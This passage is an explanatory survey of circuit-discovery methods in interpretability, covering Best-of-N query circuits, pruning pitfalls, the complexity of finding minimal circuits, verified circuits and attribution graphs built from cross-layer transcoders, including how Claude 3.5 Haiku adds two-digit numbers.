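Growing the subgraph from the output avoids this. The procedure starts with the logits and repeatedly adds a high-scoring edge whose target is already in the subgraph. Wu and Barez compare it to Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by expanding outwards from a starting point. Every edge then leads to the output, but some may not be reachable from the input. If the subgraph has an edge out of a head but none into it, the head receives only corrupted inputs and produces its corrupted output, so keeping the edge has the same effect as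 cutting it.

In practice, growth seems to have little advantage. Wu and Barez compared it with the top-$N$ rule on three simple tasks in GPT-2 Small, and the subgraphs were about equally faithful, probably because the highest-scoring edges mostly join up anyway. Growth was also much slower, taking 24 seconds to select 10,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 12 minutes to select 300,000, whereas the top-$N$ rule took less than a tenth of a second for either. They therefore use the top-$N$ rule throughout.

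### Gates fitted to one image

All these rules rely on scores for single edges, and the edges with the best scores may not work well together. An alternative is to search directly for a small set of components that reproduces the output. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, did this for image classifiers. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who found the circuit for indirect object identification.)

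Their method multiplies the output of each channel in the network by a number $\lambda_k \geq 0$, called a gate. For one image, it looks for gates that minimise

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i + \gamma \sum_k \lambda_k$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the full network gives to class $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the gated network gives to it. The first term is smallest when the two networks agree. The second term adds a cost for every open gate, which pushes most gates to zero, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the terms. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so the method can explain wrong answers as well as right ones.

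Every gate starts at 1, which gives the original network. The method then takes 30 gradient steps on the same image, keeping each gate between 0 and 10. It returns the setting with the lowest loss among those it passes through that leave the predicted class unchanged. If no setting qualifies, it opens all the gates again.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a standard classifier, and it kept 13.5% of the channels on average. Two simpler methods removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the predicted class changed, which left about 89% of the channels. In the full network, switching off the 1% of selected channels with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, reduced accuracy by about 34%, and switching off all the selected channels reduced it almost to zero.

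However, a gate can be larger than 1, in which case it amplifies its channel. Wang and colleagues allow this to compensate for the changes that gating causes, but the gated network then isn't strictly a subgraph of the original, because some of its channels run at strengths they never had on that image.

Researchers later applied the same idea to language models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, treats circuit discovery as an optimisation problem over edges. The learned mask that led the MIB leaderboard in September 2026 is another related method.

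### A route that the original network did not use

A search that checks only the output can match it while keeping the wrong connections. In a small network, for example, two neurons have the values $u = 2$ and $v = 3$ on some image. Two later neurons compute $p = \max(v - 1, 0) = 2$ and $d = \max(u - v, 0) = 0$, and the output is $p + d = 2$. Since $d$ is 0, all of the output comes from $v$ through $p$.

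If we now remove $v$ by setting it to zero, $p$ falls to 0 and $d$ rises to 2, so the output is still 2. The subgraph containing only $u$ and $d$ reproduces the output with half the neurons. Yet in the original network, deleting both $u$ and $d$ would not have changed the output.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen on a large scale. To show what the pruning objective permits, they wrote an algorithm that repeatedly removes the least important active neuron but never removes a dead one, meaning a neuron whose activation on the image is zero. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 images until 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been dead in the full network and became active only because other neurons were removed.

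The algorithm was designed to fail, so this figure shows how badly pruning can go wrong, not how badly it usually does. When Wang and colleagues' gates started at 1, the share was about 8%. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected neurons differed more from the originally active ones. Wang and colleagues used 1 without discussing the choice, and it may be why their paths were meaningful.

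To see what the selected neurons respond to, Khakzar and colleagues also restricted the network to one set of neurons and generated an image that maximised its output. For a photograph of figs, most of the sets found by pruning produced images that looked like noise, although the gates that started at 1 did better.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend ranking neurons by their contribution instead, using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients. A dead neuron scores zero on both, so it can't be selected. The images generated for the selected neurons did show figs, even with only 2% of the neurons. But ranking doesn't guarantee that the selected neurons produce the answer without the others. When Khakzar and colleagues use the selected neurons to explain an image, they hold all the other neurons at their original values, so the output stays the same whichever neurons are selected.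 This makes sense for finding the important parts of an image, but it doesn't test whether the selected neurons are enough on their own.

Something similar could happen in a language model. GPT-2's backup heads contribute more when an experimenter disables the name movers, so a search that checks only the output might keep the backups and drop the name movers. The subgraph would then produce the right name using heads that normally contribute less.

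### Why one query's scores are not enough

Wu and Barez began with plain ranking, keeping the top $N$ edges by EAP-IG score on a single query. This method produced the poor results mentioned in earlier sections. With 1,000 edges, it recovered under 50% of GPT-2 Small's performance on indirect-object sentences, compared with about 65% for a capability circuit. On astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 edges to beat random selection.

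There are two possible explanations. The model might use a large part of its network to answer an exam question, in which case no small subgraph would be faithful. Or a small faithful subgraph might exist, but EAP-IG fails to find it.

A case study on one of the indirect-object sentences suggests that the problem is in the scores. The edges that scored highest on that sentence did not form a faithful subgraph. But when Wu and Barez used scores from other sentences of the same type, some of the resulting subgraphs were small and reproduced the model's output on the original sentence.

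Different wordings of the query produced broadly similar scores, with many of the same edges near the top and bottom. Wu and Barez conclude that scores from a single query can roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, but are not precise enough to pick a set that works together. Small differences in score determine which edges are kept, and one missing edge can break a route. They compare the search to a lottery in which each wording of the query is another ticket.

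### Best-of-N sampling

Their method, Best-of-N sampling, buys several tickets and keeps the best one:

1. **Paraphrase.** Write nine other versions of the query. For exam questions, GPT-4o rewords the question. For arithmetic, the numbers change places. For indirect-object sentences, the "paraphrases" are nine other sentences from the dataset, which have different names.
2. **Score.** Run EAP-IG on each of the ten versions, which gives ten lists of scores for the same edges.
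3. **Build.** Take the top $N$ edges from each list to form ten subgraphs.
4. **Choose.** Run all ten subgraphs on the original query and keep the one with the highest NDF, the measure of closeness to the full model's output from the previous section.

The paraphrases affect only the edge scores. A subgraph found from a paraphrase still has to reproduce the model's output on the original query.

On astronomy questions, this took 132 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for scoring the original query alone. Paraphrasing and scoring need to happen only once per query, but the choice of wording must be repeated for each subgraph size, because the wording that gives the best subgraph with 5,000 edges may not give the best one with 50,000. Two faster variants reuse subgraphs that Best-of-N has found and build the sizes in between without running the model.

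Interpolated Best-of-N (iBoN) starts from the largest known subgraph smaller than the target size, then adds the highest-scoring edges from the next larger one. For example, to get 7,500 edges from known subgraphs of 5,000 and 10,000, it keeps all 5,000 edges of the smaller subgraph and adds the 2,500 highest-scoring edges found only in the larger one.

BoN-CSM (CSM stands for constraint-adaptive score matrix) merges all the known subgraphs into one ranking. It puts each edge in a tier according to the smallest known subgraph that contains it, and sorts the edges within each tier by score. A subgraph of any size then consists of the edges at the top of this list.

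The two variants can give different results. Suppose the known subgraphs are {a, b}, {a, c, d, e} and {a, c, d, f, g, h}, and the target is five edges. iBoN starts from the four-edge subgraph and adds f, g or h, whichever scores highest. BoN-CSM puts a and b in the top tier and c, d and e in the next, so it returns {a, b, c, d, e}. It keeps b even though b is missing from both larger subgraphs. Neither variant checks that its new subgraph is faithful.

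### What the query circuits recover

Wu and Barez tested the method on about 1,600 questions from nine MMLU subjects. Subgraphs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, reached an average NDF of 0.6, and results were similar in each subject. When edges were scored on the original query alone, subgraphs needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach the same level. The two faster variants did worse than full Best-of-N but clearly better than scoring one query.

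The pattern was the same in the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although the subgraphs were less faithful. On astronomy questions, single-query scoring with 300,000 edges fell short of the 0.4 that Best-of-N reached with 5,000. More paraphrases cannot make the result worse, because the method can always keep an earlier subgraph, but each new paraphrase helped less than the one before.

So a small subgraph that comes fairly close to the model's output often exists, but single-query scoring misses it. EAP-IG seemed to need hundreds of thousands of edges mostly because it selected them poorly. All these results are for questions with a one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Wu and Barez don't attempt longer answers, which would involve tracing connections across several runs of the model.

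Simple prompts may not need paraphrases. For "The doctor said that", which GPT-2 Small tends to continue with "he", EAP-IG found a subgraph with 100 edges and an NDF above 0.9 from the prompt alone. Wu and Barez used sparse autoencoders to label what passes through its nodes. Early nodes mainly carried features for doctors and medicine, and features for men became more prominent from the middle layers onwards. The attention block in layer 4 carried both kinds of feature, as well as features for women, and had many edges to later nodes.

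This was the first prompt in the dataset with both a large bias and a faithful 100-edge subgraph, so it is an example of a good result, not a typical one. Even in this subgraph, the MLP in layer 9 carries features for women, but the two parts that feed it carry none. Either the subgraph omits a connection or the autoencoders failed to detect the features there.

### How much of the gain is selection

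Best-of-N chooses a subgraph by its NDF and then reports that NDF as the result. The value is accurate, and running the same subgraph again would reproduce it. But while a close match is good evidence that a subgraph contains the right edges if it was the only one tried, it is weaker evidence if the subgraph was the best of ten.

Selecting the best-scoring subgraph can raise the score a lot. Suppose each of ten subgraphs has an independent one-in-five chance of matching the model exactly by luck, and otherwise scores 0. The average NDF would be 0.2, but the best of the ten would average $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. Single-query scoring gets about 0.2 on small subgraphs for astronomy questions, so an increase to 0.6 wouldn't be surprising even if the paraphrases added nothing useful.

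The most direct check is to give other methods ten tries as well. Wu and Barez did this with random subgraphs on astronomy questions, and the best of ten stayed near 0.2 up to about 50,000 edges. Small random subgraphs evidently all fail in much the same way, so choosing among them achieves little. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the best of any ten subgraphs would do. (Above 50,000 edges, the best random subgraph started to beat single-query scoring, so selection alone does help at larger sizes.)

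Two other controls used better candidates. One added random noise to the original query's scores before selecting the edges. The other randomly replaced 10% or 30% of the selected edges with unused ones. Both sometimes found small, faithful subgraphs for astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. Since the noise contains no information about the question, part of the gain must come from trying several similar subgraphs and keeping the best. The matches could still be real circuits, because small random changes would sometimes complete one if the original scores were nearly right. Only the improvement over noise can be credited to the paraphrases.

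Wu and Barez also argue that the candidates are variants of one mechanism. For a randomly chosen indirect-object sentence, they compared seven subgraphs of 500 edges: the capability circuit, one from the sentence itself and five from paraphrases of it. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random sets of 500 edges would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges were in every subgraph except the one from the original sentence, which suggests that the scores from that sentence missed something.

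For this task, 30–50% of the edges in the query circuits were also in the capability circuit. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both subgraphs, was around 0.3. Two subgraphs of 500 edges with this similarity share about 230 edges.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the seven subgraphs come from applying the same scoring method to very similar sentences, which makes some overlap inevitable. The 66 shared edges are also in every candidate, faithful or not, so they can't explain why one candidate does better than another. A stronger test would be to run the shared edges alone, or to count how many also appear in subgraphs for an unrelated task. These comparisons also use indirect-object sentences, for which a common mechanism was already known. The case for Best-of-N rests mostly on exam questions,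 and it is much less clear that different exam questions share a mechanism.

The gender-bias experiment from the previous section is better evidence because the circuits were not selected on the outcome it measured. Removing features found in the best of ten circuits reduced the bias by 0.810 logits over 32 prompts, compared with 0.234 for features from the worst. The reduction per feature was also larger (0.073 against 0.014), so the difference was not only due to the best circuits having more features to remove.

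In a second version of the experiment, Wu and Barez built only one circuit for each of 50 prompts, rather than selecting among candidates, and divided the prompts by NDF. The bias fell by 0.912 logits for the 27 prompts with an NDF above 0.8, and by 0.320 for the other 23. The first group started with a slightly larger bias (3.4 against 3.1 logits), but this is too small to account for the difference. A high NDF therefore seems to identify circuits that are more useful for changing the model's behaviour. It is not known whether the same is true of a 5,000-edge circuit for an exam question.

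### What a held-out test would look like

Machine learning researchers usually correct for this kind of selection by choosing on one set of data and reporting results on another. A single query has no second set, but the experimenter can choose the subgraph with one measurement and evaluate it with a different one.

The other answer options are a good place to start, because $L$ compares the correct option only with the average of the other three. Suppose A is correct and the full model gives options A to D logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1, so $L = 4$. A subgraph with logits of 4, 7, −4 and −3 also has $L = 4$, so its NDF is 1, even though it would answer B. An experimenter could choose the subgraph by $L$ and then report how closely it reproduces all four logits, or at least whether it picks the same option.

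One could also choose the subgraph with the usual corrupted query, then test it with replacement values from an unrelated question that has the same options. A subgraph that matched the model because of a lucky combination of kept and corrupted values would probably fail. Another test could use a new paraphrase that had no role in the scoring or the choice, although a failure there might only mean that the model handles the new wording differently.

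Whatever the measurement, the random and noise-based controls should get the same number of tries and the same test. Wu and Barez do not report such a test for exam questions, so 0.6 is best read as what a search over ten candidates can achieve.

### Why the smallest subgraph is hard to find

Best-of-N gives an upper limit on the number of edges needed to reach a given faithfulness. If it uses 5,000 edges, a better search might use only 500. Checking every subgraph is infeasible, since even GPT-2 Small has more than $10^{1900}$ subgraphs with exactly 1,000 edges.

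There is probably no efficient method that always works. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this problem for networks made only of MLP layers. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known algorithm can find one in a reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

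Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. They also rule out several weaker guarantees, such as finding the right answer with high probability.

A circuit for all inputs is even harder to find, because just checking a proposed circuit would mean comparing it with the model on every possible input. The single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Good solvers exist for satisfiability, although they too can fail on large or difficult cases.

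The number of faithful circuits matters for the selection objection, because a match is less informative if thousands of unrelated subgraphs of the same size would also match. An exact count is not feasible in general, so random samples like those of Wu and Barez are a reasonable substitute.

A weaker goal that is easy to reach is a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is faithful and contains at least one known component whose removal breaks it. Removing components one at a time, in any order, must at some point turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a point in about 15 checks for GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of components that do nothing.

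Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC, which removes edges one by one. ACDC is so fast that it probably doesn't solve the hard problem of finding minimal circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which can look minimal.

These are worst-case results, and they assume that removed neurons output zero and that the circuit matches the model's output exactly. The problem is also NP-complete when removed neurons take their activations from another input instead. A trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, given how existing methods perform. A fast method that returns 5,000 edges may have found a circuit close to the smallest, but we can't assume that the model needed that many.

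### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can prove some properties of a circuit when the network is small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this with neural network verifiers, which are programs that can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region.

A verifier can check a circuit once the full network and a copy of the circuit are joined into one larger network with a shared input. It must prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the original. This requires much more than a match on one input or on a sample. The verifier can also certify that the circuit stays faithful when the removed components take any values they could have for inputs in a given region, which addresses the usual complaint that the choice of replacement value is arbitrary.

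The experiments compared certified circuits with circuits checked only on sampled images. In both cases, the algorithm starts with the full network and removes components as long as the remaining circuit still passes the check. The components are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images).

| Dataset | Size, sampled check | Size, certified | Sampled circuits robust over the whole region | Time to certify |
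|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find, but most stopped matching the network somewhere in the region. The certified circuits match it throughout the region and needed at most about three extra components on average. A circuit can apparently pass a test on a few points while lacking one or two components that matter only at other points nearby.

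Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a network with six components and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with $\oplus$. $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, so the result is $x_2$.

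| Circuit | Kind of minimality | Effect of removing components |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ | Quasi-minimal | Removing $v_1$ breaks it, but removing $v_4$ and $v_5$ together does not |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Locally minimal | Removing any one breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset-minimal | Removing anything breaks it, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
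| $v_1$ | Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller |

The earlier test for a minimal subgraph, which removes one edge at a time, establishes only local minimality. The example also shows that two circuits can both be faithful on every input yet share no components, as with $v_1$ alone and the pair $v_2, v_4$.

Removing components one by one always leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary measures of faithfulness don't have this property. Here, $v_1$ is faithful alone but not when $v_2$ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee for inputs and replacement values has this property under certain conditions on which values can occur together.

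The same property can be used to calculate a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. If removing a certain set of components always breaks the network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that set. Given many such sets, one can calculate the fewest components that include a member of each, and no faithful circuit can be smaller than that. In some runs, the circuit that Hadad and colleagues found by removing components step by step was this size, which proves it was as small as possible.

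All these networks are small image classifiers from the verification literature, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Text would be a further problem because a slightly changed token embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token, whereas an image is still valid after a slight change to the brightness of every pixel. A useful guarantee for a language model would have to cover other changes, such as a set of possible rewordings.

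## Graphs of features built through a replacement model

Query circuits are hard to read because their nodes are whole heads and MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues instead build their attribution graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces the model's MLPs with the transcoder, corrects it to match the original model on one prompt, and measures how its features affect one another and the output.

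They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP.

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read at one token position. Their activations are

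$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is the encoder vector of one feature. Its dot product with $x^\ell$ is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps this value if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token.

The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

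$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

For example, a feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of each layer from layer 3 to the last.

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \left\lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined together. The first term penalises inaccurate estimates. The second penalises active features. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, this term roughly counts the features that are active, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs.

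A per-layer transcoder is simpler, but its graphs tend to contain long chains of near-copies. The vectors in the residual stream grow with depth in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to read it. A per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1 that write to many layers. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 edges with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

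Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reached "Denmark".

### Running the model with its MLPs replaced

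The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features gave an error of 21.7%, even with 235 active per token.

These figures measure how well the transcoder performs when its inputs come from the original model. A harder test is to replace all the MLPs at once and run the resulting *replacement model* on its own. An error in an early layer then changes the input to every later layer, so the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

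For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public collection of varied text. To exclude trivial cases, they kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. On the other half of the test prompts, a graph of the uncorrected replacement model would explain an answer that the original didn't give.

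### Matching the original on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They first run the original model and record its activations, then make three changes to the replacement model:

- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each token, at their recorded values.
- They do the same for the numbers by which layer normalisation divides.
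- They add the transcoder's error, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, to its output at every layer and token position.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. They match by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is any good. They would also match if the transcoder's features were never active, because the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP.

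Each error term becomes an error node in the graph. It can affect later nodes, but it has no incoming edges because it is a constant taken from the recorded run. It also has no readable meaning. When a reader traces a path back to an error node, the path stops there, so the reader can't find out what caused the error.

This sometimes makes the graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph had features related to refusal near the output, but the researchers could not trace them back to whatever in the request had triggered the refusal.

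### Why the edges add up

The graph has four types of node: the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. The weight of the edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which one unit of $s$ directly changes the pre-activation of $t$. "Directly" means without passing through another feature. Written out,

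$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^\top J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that $s$ uses for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the signal changes between the two, summed over all routes through residual connections and attention heads.

This only works because of the frozen values. Suppose a feature adds 2 to a signal at one token, and a later head reads that token with an attention weight of 0.5. The head passes on 1. If the feature adds 4 instead and the attention weight stays the same, the head passes on 2. In the original model, however, the larger signal might raise the weight to 0.9, and the head would pass on 3.6. The effect per unit would then depend on how strong the signal already was, so no single number could label the edge. Normalisation causes the same problem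 because the number it divides by depends on the whole vector.

With these values frozen, and with features in place of the MLPs, the pre-activation of $t$ is a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The sum includes edges from embeddings and error nodes, whose weights use the node's vector instead of $a_s$ and a decoder. For example, let one feature have an activation of 2 and a $w$ of 0.8, and another an activation of 1.5 and a $w$ of −0.4. Their edges are 1.6 and −0.6. If an embedding adds 0.7 and an error node adds 0.3, then $h_t = 2$. Since JumpReLU doesn't change values above its threshold, the activation of $t$ is also 2, and the four edges account for all of it. (Some transcoders add a constant to the pre-activation, and the edges then account for the rest.)

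Hanna and colleagues note that a single backward pass from a target node gives all its incoming edges exactly. The attribution patching scores described earlier only approximate the effect of changing an edge. But the edges from the backward pass are exact only for the local replacement model, with its frozen attention, so they don't predict exactly how the original model would respond to a change.

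### Completeness and replacement scores

The outputs match by design, so the faithfulness scores from earlier sections can't show how much an unpruned attribution graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, using two scores based on the influence matrix.

Both scores are easier to understand using the backward walk from the earlier section, which starts at the output and ends at a token embedding or an error node.

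The *replacement score* is the probability that the walk ends at an embedding:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of embeddings}}{\text{influence of embeddings} + \text{influence of error nodes}}$$

The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's incoming weight that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting more. It equals the proportion of steps in the walk that don't land on an error node.

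In the small graph used earlier, the embeddings $a$ and $b$ have influences of 0.5 and 0.25, and the error node $e$ has 0.25. The replacement score is therefore $0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75$. A walk takes an average of 1.75 steps, including 0.25 steps onto $e$, so the completeness score is $1.5/1.75 \approx 0.86$.

The replacement score is stricter because a single error node ends the walk, however many steps came before it. Ameisen and colleagues give the scores of two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone":

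| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two are almost equally complete, and path length probably explains most of the large gap between their replacement scores. If each step has a 20% chance of landing on an error node, a walk of 2.3 steps reaches the prompt with a probability of about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. The per-layer figures, a 22% chance and 3.7 steps, give $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. The calculation is rough because the path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt, but both results are close to the reported scores. The cross-layer transcoder seems to do better mainly because its paths have fewer steps, not because each step is more accurate.

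A replacement model that imitates the original's output better doesn't necessarily give a better graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

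### Pruning trades completeness for size

The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. To score the smaller graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", this gave the following results:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
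|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

A person could study a 27-node graph in an afternoon, but more than 40% of the influence-weighted input to its nodes would come from errors or from nodes no longer shown. The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, raises that share by only 4 percentage points.

Lindsey and colleagues' version adds a removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token position before taking absolute values. If two removed features share a layer and position and add +8 and −8 to the same node, their contributions cancel out, and removing them doesn't lower the score. This partly corrects for the way absolute values exaggerate such pairs.

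Training the transcoder with a stronger penalty on active features also makes the graph smaller. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with pruning and found that a mixture of the two works best. They suggest training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a convenient test because researchers can check a feature's behavior on every problem of the same kind. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature active whenever the first number ends in 6 produces parallel stripes, and one active when the total is close to 92 produces a diagonal band.

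The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer.

On the ones-digit path, some features are active because the first number ends in 6, and others because the second ends in 9. Together they activate features for the combination "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. These activate features for totals that end in 5.

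On the magnitude path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to other lookup features, which lead to features for a total of roughly 92. Another path represents the size somewhat more precisely. The results combine in features for totals ending in 95, which, together with the earlier features, push the output towards "95".

The lookup step is necessary, given how features work. The pre-activation of a feature that reads directly from the two numbers is a sum $u(x) + v(y)$, with one part for each number. Suppose we want such a feature to be active whenever the total is 5. It must be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

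$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be as well, so the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4. It therefore can't detect a total of 5 in one step, but it can detect one particular pair of digits, because a high enough threshold requires both parts. A later feature can then collect all the pairs that give the same last digit.

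To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in the original model and observed the effect on later features and the answer. They set each group to the negative of its normal value, which suppresses it more strongly than setting it to zero would, and kept the attention patterns fixed.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole ones-digit path but left the features for a total near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98. Suppressing the features for a first number near 30 weakened the magnitude path but not the ones-digit path.

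The interventions are good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the size of the answer separately, but they don't show how it chooses a digit when one of its inputs is missing. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the answer of 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" would then give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

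The features were harder to label than the finished diagram suggests. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary texts that activated the lookup feature for "6 plus 9", they thought it detected totals ending in 5. Plots of the feature's activity across the 10,000 sums revealed the mistake. Most subjects have no comparable set of inputs to check, so a similar mistake about features for refusal, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

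Lookup tables may also not be the right description. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but their own graphs of addition do not show a helix. They think transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

### Open tools and larger models

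At first only Anthropic could make these graphs. In May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, an open-source library written by participants in its fellowship programme. It also released a website, hosted by Neuronpedia, where anyone can make a graph without installing software. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the fellows had already used the library on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, small models from Google and Meta. Circuit-tracer keeps most of the transcoder on disk and loads parts only when it needs them, so it uses about as much memory as the model alone.

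It originally worked only with per-layer transcoders. Version 0.2.0 added support for cross-layer ones, along with ready-made transcoders for the same two models (Neuronpedia, *The Residual Stream*). Hanna and colleagues' documentation for version 0.5.0 also lists a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open model, and per-layer ones for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion. Neuronpedia (2026) added graphs that also trace attention, as well as support for transcoders trained at Meta.

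These open models are much smaller than laboratories' current leading models. Outsiders can't train a transcoder for a closed model because they can't access its activations, so graphs of closed models have to come from the companies that built them. The most detailed published graphs of a closed model are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now an old model.

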